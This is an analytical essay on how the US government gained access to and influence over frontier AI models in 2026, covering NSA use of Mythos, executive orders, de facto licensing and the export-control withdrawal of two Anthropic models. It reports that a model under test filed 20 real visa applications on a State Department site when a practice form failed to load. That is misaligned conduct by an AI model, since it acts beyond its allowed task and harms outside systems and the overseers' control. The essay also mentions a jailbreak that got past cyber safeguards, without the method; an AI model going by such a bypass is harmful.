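In mid-April the White House and Anthropic were discussing the use of Mythos Preview inside the federal government, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two unnamed sources saying the NSA was already using the model. At the time, the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and was trying to cut the company off. The report did not specify how the NSA was using Mythos. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

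In May, Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) also reported that the NSA had been testing Mythos, citing "multiple people familiar with the matter". In the same article, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said on the record that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA "the most capable hacking tools". Later that month, *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of a New York Times article, cited unnamed US officials as saying that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the NSA to keep using an Anthropic model despite the designation. Three news organisations have cited their own sources, so the NSA's use of Mythos is about as well established as it can be without the agency's confirmation.

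The same officials described a classified NSA contract that Anthropic and the government were finalising. The Pentagon had demanded the right to put Anthropic's technology to "any lawful use", a phrase other companies had accepted. The officials said the NSA contract omits that phrase and keeps the model away from Americans' data. The intelligence agencies could accept this fairly easily because the law already restricts their spying on Americans. Even so, Anthropic had apparently written limits into a deal with an agency that is part of the Pentagon, while the Pentagon was trying to exclude the company.

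Cyber Command avoided the quarrel by planning not to depend on any single company. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said in April that it was building systems that could switch between models from different companies. He was willing to give operators an open-source Chinese model if they wanted one. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), 2026 was the first year the command had money set aside for AI programmes. Novotny's job covers both attack and defence, and he ruled out tools that act without human oversight. At that time, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre had Mythos Preview, but CISA did not.

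A task force spanning Cyber Command and the NSA became public in May. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* cites three unnamed people, interviewed by Politico, who said General Rudd had announced it in an internal email. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, with technical help mainly from the NSA's AI Security Center. The NSA officially describes that centre's work as defensive, but the task force is meant to work out how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks, where Cyber Command and the NSA also plan operations.

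Politico reported that the immediate cause of the task force was the arrival of models that find flaws faster than the best human hackers. This is some of the better evidence that hacking ability moves governments to act, in this case toward more access, because the task force closely followed the finding and insiders gave that explanation. But the task force deals with models from OpenAI, Google and others in general, so it may also reflect a wider wish to catch up on AI.

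### Running a commercial model on a classified network

An NSA analyst cannot send an intercepted message to a developer's servers as an ordinary customer would. The agencies design their classified networks never to connect to the public internet, and the data centres behind them are physically separate from commercial ones. The developer therefore supplies a copy of the model's weights, and someone with a clearance loads it onto machines inside the network, where the analyst's questions and the model's answers stay. Those machines often belong to another company, because the agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business.

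This separation makes it slow to bring in a new model. In May the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require special liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. The classified data centres had too few of these chips, which made it harder for the CIA and the NSA to test or use those versions. Mythos could also run on older chips, though less efficiently, and officials said the shortage was the reason for Wiles's decision. The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, which Congress still had to grant, and began to move $800 million from other budgets. Even with the money, the cloud companies would need a long time to build the data centres. OpenAI faced another obstacle because its contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA.

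Computing power was scarce on Anthropic's side too. The Wall Street Journal reported in April that the White House had rejected the company's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more firms. Officials had security concerns, but they also feared that more users would leave less capacity for the government, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Seeking priority access to a scarce service is a mild form of seeking exclusive use. The White House's position did not prevail, and in early June Anthropic announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

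Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* points out that "access" may mean that an agency uses a company's service, runs a copy in a government environment, or receives a model to test the security of classified networks. The table compares these with downloading an open-weight model, such as the Chinese one Novotny had in mind. The entries show the usual arrangement, which a contract can change.

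| Arrangement | Where the weights are | Who can change the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run service | On servers the developer controls | The developer, at any time | The developer, at once |
| Copy in a government environment | On isolated machines, often a cloud company's | The developer makes a new version, and the government or the cloud company installs it | Whoever controls the machines, though the developer can end support and withhold new versions |
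| Access for security testing | Either of the above | Usually the developer | The developer, when the testing programme ends |
| Downloaded open-weight model | On the agency's own machines | The agency | Nobody outside the government |

A copy on a classified network gives an agency partial custody, because no outside connection reaches it and the developer probably cannot switch it off. But a contract like the one the officials described still limits what the agency may do with it. The agency may also be unable to take the weights off the machine, because a developer can deliver them encrypted so that the hardware can run the model but staff cannot copy it. The public reports do not establish where the weights of the NSA's Mythos are, so it remains unproven that the agency has a copy.

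### The June memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI for the military and the intelligence agencies and replaced President Biden's memorandum on the same subject. A classified annex was due within 90 days.

It gave the agencies 120 days, until early October, to revise how they buy AI. They were to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, to close the gap between what the public and their own staff can use. It also called for a plan, within 90 days, for high-security computing facilities and an AI test range, which would address the chip shortage.

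The memorandum's provisions for working more closely with industry are mostly about preventing the theft of models. It calls for the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their models, including against distillation. The government could share intelligence about threats, help vet employees, stage joint mock attacks and help secure data centres. Aschenbrenner thought the need for such protection made a government project necessary, but the memorandum offers it without one. Companies can decline the help, and nothing in the text transfers their model weights to the state.

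The strongest provision covers models the military already depends on. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of such a model, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies are to end its contracts as far as the law permits, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

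*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memo by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memo reflects the government's dependence on technology it did not design and cannot replicate, which leads it to offer companies contracts, threaten to cancel them, and keep rival suppliers available. He thinks the ban on "kill switches" settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open whether the company, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress decides what the system may lawfully do. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits.

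Suppose Anthropic supplies a copy of Mythos to the NSA and later regrets it. Under a contract with the new clause, the agency could keep running that copy but could not make Anthropic hand over the next version. At the pace of AI progress in 2026, the copy might fall behind openly available models within a year. Agencies can guard against this by having other suppliers. The clause therefore gives the government something like custody of one ageing version, while the company keeps its weights and its other customers.

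It is less clear how the clause fits with limits like those in the NSA contract. A written promise not to use a model on Americans' data is compatible with the clause because it does not disable anything. But if the company trains the model to refuse such requests, the model itself prevents the use, and the text does not specify whether that counts as disabling it.

The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but the privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the memorandum and the executive order signed three days earlier as a "more cautious, custodial stance". "Cautious" is an odd word for the memorandum, at least, since its main criticism of earlier policy is that agencies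 adopted AI too slowly. The memorandum also does not give agencies custody of a company's weights.

### Engineers at the NSA, and a model withdrawn

In the same week, the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to adapt Mythos and support its use. Summaries of the report differ on whether the NSA is using the model for offensive operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* states that it is, then adds that the model "could" be used to break into networks in China or Iran and that the engineers' part in active operations is unclear. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) treats any offensive use as unconfirmed.

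In August, current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to check how well the model could identify weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Looking for weaknesses in a foreign network is ordinary preparation for breaking into it, so the NSA is probably interested in more than defence. But no named official has confirmed that Mythos has helped with a break-in.

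The engineers' presence also bears on control. If the report is right, the NSA needed Anthropic's staff to make the model useful for its work. The engineers may have altered the model, perhaps by training it to refuse less often, but if so, they had Anthropic's consent.

Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer model, Mythos 5, after the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic and the company pulled back its two most advanced models. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* cites two unnamed people. One said that some NSA analysts were told on a Friday that their access would end. The other thought that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. An unnamed US official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use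 it came through Project Glasswing. The administration later lifted the restrictions that had affected the agency.

This episode is the best available evidence about what kind of access the NSA had to Mythos 5. A US government order about a company's exports caused the agency's analysts to lose the model. The order would have had no obvious way to do that if the NSA had held the weights and could run them without anyone's permission. Access to earlier versions may have been harder to cut off, because of a separate contract or because they ran on a government network, though neither source said so.

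### From August to December

"We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an audience in Bethesda, Maryland, in August. He did not name the companies involved or the models already in use, or say whether the NSA had received any model before its release. The agency's aim differs from the forecasts. *AI 2027* has the government backing one leading company, and Aschenbrenner expected the companies to merge. An agency that wants every model on the market has reason to want several companies making them.

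The uses that officials have described in public are often mundane. David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, wants AI to help analysts sift the data the agency collects, and said that work that now takes days or weeks would go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The CIA's deputy director has described AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft and edit their judgements (ExecutiveBiz, 2026). Neither job requires a model that is good at hacking, so hacking ability explains only part of the agencies' demand.

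DiMolfetta reported that the NSA's reorganisation around mission centres, including one for AI, was due to start in October. An unnamed source expected the reorganisation to reach full capacity in January 2027. The agency had chosen the centres' directors but not announced their names. The AI centre gives the technology a senior advocate and probably a budget within the NSA.

The Army made the plainest on-the-record statement about using AI for attack. On 12 October, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said the command was building a workforce of AI agents to help run, defend "or attack" networks. The work began in April with a few roles, such as exploitation analyst, and had grown to cover an entire defensive team. He said his staff ask, for each task, whether an agent may act alone or a person should check. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI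 Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes him as saying that a person still oversees all of the work. He didn't say which companies' models the agents use or whether any agent had taken part in a real attack.

AI then began to affect codebreaking, the NSA's oldest business. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. The agencies had assessed the findings with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that their statement does not name the affected systems. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA told agencies that work with national security systems to move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and to isolate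 and monitor anything they could not fix at once.

A signals-intelligence agency has good reason to keep a new way of reading encrypted messages secret. Here the companies found the weaknesses, and the NSA helped warn the public that they existed. The agency may still use the details against foreign traffic while others upgrade. But it does not appear to have been able to decide alone whether the discoveries stayed secret, as it might have if its own mathematicians had made them.

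### "Digital nuclear weapons"

On 30 June, CIA director John Ratcliffe said on the record that it would be "not misplaced" to call frontier models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Agence France-Presse, in The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, interpreted this as a tacit defence of the administration's strict approach to model releases, which had limited new models from Anthropic and OpenAI to small groups of approved users that month.

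Taken literally, the comparison is an argument for the American government to control frontier models itself, as it does its nuclear weapons, rather than rent them from a company that also has commercial customers. But the CIA was behaving like a large customer. Ratcliffe was speaking at a conference held by Amazon Web Services, which used the occasion to announce a $1 billion credit programme for the intelligence agencies. He told the audience that he had met Elon Musk and executives from Amazon, Google and Dell. The CIA has since set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for companies that want to work with it.

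Himes spoke of hacking tools, Kosiba of all the models, and Novotny of replacing one supplier's product with another's. None of them asked in these remarks to hold a company's model weights. Ratcliffe's language could still strengthen the case for gatekeeping, because people who think of a model as a nuclear weapon will more readily accept strict limits on who else may use it. The agencies could keep buying models under such limits.

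### Britain and the allies

Axios reported that by April the British intelligence services had said they had access to Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute, a civilian body. It is not clear whether this access lets intelligence officers put their own problems to the model or only see the results of the institute's evaluations. Either way, the services relied on an outside organisation, which in turn relied on Anthropic's willingness to supply the model.

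Britain also belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On the Monday after the NSA's analysts got their notices, the alliance warned publicly that frontier models could sharply change cyber threats within months. According to Defense One, it warned that the models would speed up both attackers and defenders. If that is right, taking the best model away from defenders would weaken cyber defense, and the members have an interest in sharing such models with each other as well as keeping them from rivals.

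NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in a November exercise with OpenAI's help. The company gave them its most advanced cybersecurity AI, according to Tucker (2026) in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*. Most of NATO's 32 member countries are outside the Five Eyes.

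## What power does the NSA have over the release of new models?

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the NSA a formal role in decisions about who gets new AI models. The order lets the agency's director decide how good at hacking a model must be to need special handling, but it does not let him stop a release. Yet by the end of June, OpenAI had held back a model at the government's request, and critics were calling the new arrangement a licensing system.

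### What the order says

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmark to test models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they were to design a voluntary framework through which developers could bring their models to the government.

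The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must first consult the National Cyber Director (who advises the president on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. Because the phrase follows a sentence about the threshold, it could mean, read strictly, that the director sets only the threshold and that the order names nobody to decide whether a particular model has crossed it. In practice the NSA probably does both. The officials the director consults cannot outvote him, unlike in the equities process for software flaws, where ten bodies vote and the NSA can lose.

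Suppose an American company, Larkfield, is training a model called Heron, and its own tests in April show that Heron writes exploits well. Larkfield can ask the government whether the order covers Heron, but it can also say nothing, because the order does not require developers to report or submit a model.

Larkfield can ask officials to test Heron. If they find that it exceeds the threshold, Larkfield may learn the result but not which test decided it, because the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order provides no appeal, but the label doesn't require Larkfield to do anything, so Larkfield could ignore it.

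The next step is early access. Larkfield plans to give Heron to twelve banks and software firms on 1 June and to sell it to everyone from 1 August. Under the framework, Larkfield could let the government use Heron for up to 30 days before the twelve firms get it, so from 2 May at the earliest. It could also offer ten days, or none. The order puts the government ahead of everyone else outside the company, but press accounts were often vague about this timing. For example, the summary of CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes developers sharing previews "before they are released to the public". Under that rule, the government might not get Heron until July, when the twelve firms would already have had it for a month.

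That head start could help the NSA's spies as well as its testers. The order calls for terms that protect Larkfield's secrets and govern how officials use the model, but it does not address flaws found with Heron in other companies' software. If an NSA tester used Heron to find the mail program's overlong-name flaw on 10 May, the agency would have three weeks before any of the twelve firms could find it the same way. The equities process might then let the agency keep the flaw secret.

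Finally, Larkfield and the government "collaborate" to select the firms that get Heron early. If officials objected to one of the twelve, say a German bank, the order does not specify whose view would prevail, so on paper Larkfield could include the bank anyway. Section 3 does not cover the public launch in August.

Section 3 ends by saying that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that statement applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves all the powers departments have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Larkfield may refuse at every step of the framework, but it would have to consider what another department might do next.

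### Why hacking ability is the only test

A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The order gives no reason for this. One likely explanation is the order's origin, which the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. The rest of the order is also about computer security, from defending government networks to prosecuting people who hack with AI. The NSA also knows more about hacking than about biology.

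The order's narrow test makes it some of the best evidence that hacking ability moves governments to act. The government issued it within two months of a finding about one model's cyber capability, wrote that capability into the rule, and left out equally advanced models that lack it. But the government only offered to test models and help choose their first users, which is far from taking custody of them.

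According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Trump cancelled a signing planned for a Thursday in May because he thought the order might be too burdensome, then signed it on a Tuesday with one change. Claims that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days instead of 30, or made the review mandatory, remain unconfirmed. When the order seemed to have been abandoned, Ball, who opposes nationalisation, and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed that the system it proposed was probably worse than nothing.

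### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials planned to discuss it with companies on 4 August.

Unlike the benchmark, the framework is not classified, according to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text, the names of participants and the rules on who gets access to the models. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* lists the defendants as the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser. The White House replied that some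 of the tests could involve classified information. A spokesperson said of the rest that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The group wanted a court to order disclosure by 30 September, but the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model on them, and the score would then be a poor measure of the model's skill. A list of the hacking tasks that the NSA considers difficult might also help a foreign intelligence service.

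But that argument does not cover the framework, or even the threshold. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that export rules for encryption stated the key length at which they applied, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The NSA could likewise publish a rough description of the capability that triggers a review. Outsiders could then judge whether the threshold was so high that dangerous models escaped review, or so low that the agencies had more models than they could test properly.

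The NSA was taking a key role in the testing programme by August, according to Defense One. OpenAI is the clearest known participant. Sam Altman said in September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and he called the process "productive". His statement is good evidence that the review took place, but OpenAI needs the government's goodwill, so his praise is weak evidence that the process worked well. Other companies may have taken part without saying so, because neither the agencies nor the developers have to publish results or even confirm that a review happened, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

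The order does not mention open-weight models, and whether the framework excludes them is unconfirmed. The procedure suits them badly because published weights are available to everyone at once, while a company that sells access can admit the government first, then a few partners and then the public. An American publisher could still submit its model to the NSA before release, but a Chinese company such as Z.ai has little reason to do so, which leaves the NSA to test the model after it is public.

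The National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a leak reported by Politico and relayed by enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A senior US official said that the companies were American, that this was the policy for every new frontier model, and that the government wanted to make sure American systems were safe first.

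Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. It had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a group of US organisations. It said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that his staff still tested some leading models before release, including Astra. The request could also affect British spies, who had said in April that they had access to Mythos Preview through the institute.

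### GPT-5.6 and its first customers

In June, while the agencies were still writing the framework, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 and showed the government the model and its plans. On 26 June it opened the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

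OpenAI narrowed a release, and its chief executive, Altman, said publicly that the government had asked it to. This is gatekeeping, but neither OpenAI nor Altman named the agency, so the episode does not prove that the NSA was the gatekeeper. It also proves little about the framework, which did not yet exist.

Accounts differ on how far the government controlled the customer list. OpenAI wrote that the partners were ones "whose participation has been shared with the government". That could mean that OpenAI chose the partners and gave officials their names, or that officials reviewed the names and removed some. TecnoAndroid's account of the Protect Democracy suit includes the stronger claim that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement to limit its most advanced models to partners selected by the government. OpenAI's own statement is firmer evidence, and OpenAI did not say in it that officials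 vetted anyone. De Mooy noted in August that the criteria for selecting approved organisations were still unpublished.

Under an unwritten arrangement, a company may change its plans because it expects officials to object. If Larkfield knows that officials will read its list of twelve partners, it may drop the German bank before sending the list. Officials would then have influenced the choice without rejecting anyone, and no document would record their influence.

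### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The government sets the standard, influences who gets early access and affects the date of the public launch, all without a law from Congress. Conner makes the same charge in the title of his Lawfare article. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, had already reached the same conclusion on 29 June, when GPT-5.6 was still waiting for approval (Lee, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*).

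Conner relies mainly on timing. OpenAI agreed to a limited launch two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, and he infers that the order influenced that decision. This is plausible, though OpenAI may also have wanted time to test its safeguards, or thought that officials' concerns were reasonable.

He also calls the export order a stark contradiction of the promise not to create a licensing requirement. That reads too much into the text, because the disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises, and the Commerce Department acted under export law. But that narrow scope supports his practical argument, because if the disclaimer leaves every other power intact, it gives very little protection to a company that refuses.

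The comparison with an ordinary licence partly favours the administration. A drug company breaks the law if it sells a new medicine without approval, whereas Larkfield could legally launch Heron without talking to the NSA. But the drug company can read the standard it has to meet, receive reasons for a refusal and challenge them in court, and the order gives Larkfield none of this. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. De Mooy accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, but objects that a process without published thresholds or time limits depends on relationships and often on politics.

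As examples of possible abuse, Conner says an administration could treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee, or delay one company's model while allowing a rival's release. He has no evidence that either has happened, and he concedes that the government may have had legitimate grounds to act against Mythos. He wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

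The administration has defended its secrecy more than it has answered the charge that its reviews amount to licensing. Its best reply is that the text of the order lets developers refuse. The senior official's remark about a policy for every new frontier model weakens that reply, since a company can hardly treat a standing White House policy as a casual request. The most useful evidence would be a case in which a leading American developer openly declined a review and launched its model without penalty, but none is publicly known.

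"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, but it describes the NSA's own role poorly. The Commerce Department issued the export order, the National Cyber Director's office made the request about Britain, and an unnamed part of the government asked OpenAI to wait. The NSA provides a judgement that other officials can use. If its director finds that Heron is covered, an official who wants to restrict Heron can cite that classified finding, and Larkfield may not know enough about the tests to dispute it.

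### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The members include Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth, and the outside participants include David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Clayton and the vice chairs answer to the president and his chief of staff, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

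Clayton's appointment seems to give only partial support to the forecast that intelligence agencies will take over. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that the agencies wanted a larger part in evaluating advanced models. But the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and does not command the NSA, and General Rudd, who does, is not among the four leaders. Clayton is also a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. He has pointed to that agency and the Federal Reserve as examples of how to manage the risks of AI, and both supervise companies that remain privately owned.

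The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report to the president (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its agenda is much wider than the order's single test. The report, due around 12 February 2027, is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Force also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

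The Force has a broad mandate to coordinate and recommend, but no announced power to approve or block a model. In its first case, an Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported this itself and that the Force then told developers they must disclose such incidents immediately. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Yet participants at the first formal meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The charter lists a legal duty to report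 as a question for the Force to study, which suggests that its leaders did not think such a duty already existed.

Michael is designing the channel developers will use to report break-ins, jailbreaks and similar events, so the Pentagon may hear of them early. Clayton and the National Cyber Director run a working group on the White House accord, a voluntary pledge on safety controls that six companies signed in September. The Force has also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report serious incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software vendor, and its claim needs confirmation.

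Members of the Force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 3 December. The companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for a review by independent board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates were the most concrete result by early December. The auditors will work for the companies, and neither the NSA nor any other agency gains a right to inspect or stop a model.

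### What civilian bodies keep

The June order gives more tasks to civilian departments than to the NSA. The table also includes the chemistry tests, which come from a separate programme.

| Function | Who leads | The NSA's part |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold for covered models | NSA director | Decides after consulting others |
| Building the benchmark and the framework | Treasury, War and Homeland Security | Acts for the Department of War |
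| Forming the clearinghouse for flaws found by AI | Treasury | Consulted |
| Directing the defence of civilian federal networks | CISA | None stated |
| Helping hospitals, small banks and utilities to get AI security tools | CISA | None stated |
| Prosecuting people who hack with AI | Attorney General | None stated |
| Testing models on dangerous chemistry | CAISSI, with private partners | None stated |

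CISA's work with hospitals and banks could conflict with the NSA's interests. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The better CISA does this, the sooner defenders will find flaws that the NSA might have wanted to use. If the NSA had meant to reserve the best hacking models for itself, it probably would not have wanted this provision.

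The Justice Department has since created its own AI task force to organise its investigations and deal with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the civilian body whose work is closest to the NSA's role under the order. It still works on risks that the order leaves out. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test, developed with Scale AI, of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. But the order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role on the cyber benchmark, and the centre's position has weakened. It has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety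 Are Reporting* (2026) cites two unnamed former officials who said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Its public evaluations had let outsiders compare a developer's claims with independent results. Without them, a company or a senator who doubts an NSA finding about a new model has no published government test to check it against.

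## Can a government withdraw a model or take it over?

The June executive order let developers refuse a review, but ten days after Trump signed it, his administration used export law to get two models off the market. This is the best evidence of how far the US government can go against a developer's wishes, though no court decided whether it was lawful. Taking possession of a model would be much harder, because most of the laws officials might use don't cover a company's weights.

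### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of security experts and infrastructure operators, with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went on general sale with a filter that passes risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that the filter would activate in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to the Indian Express. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said it had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

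Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and runs Anthropic's models in its cloud. That week, Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak that got past some of Fable's cyber safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to the reconstruction in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking ability of every leading model, including those of Anthropic's competitors. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

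On Friday, 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. At about 1 p.m., according to Axios's source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, which they did not explain. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer, but its older models stayed available. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump approved the decision.

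Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Fable stayed off the market. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

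For those last few days in June, a cabinet secretary kept the list of who could use Mythos 5 and could remove names at any time. This was direct gatekeeping, much firmer than OpenAI's consultations with the government over GPT-5.6. But Anthropic held the weights throughout. In return for the relief, it promised only to cooperate by looking for security risks and working with officials on release standards for the models.

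### Was Fable dangerous?

The government gave its reasons piecemeal. The letter cited the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote the next day that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, which he said made a cyber weapon operable. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds the concern that China might copy the model by distillation. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none exceeded the level of Mythos.

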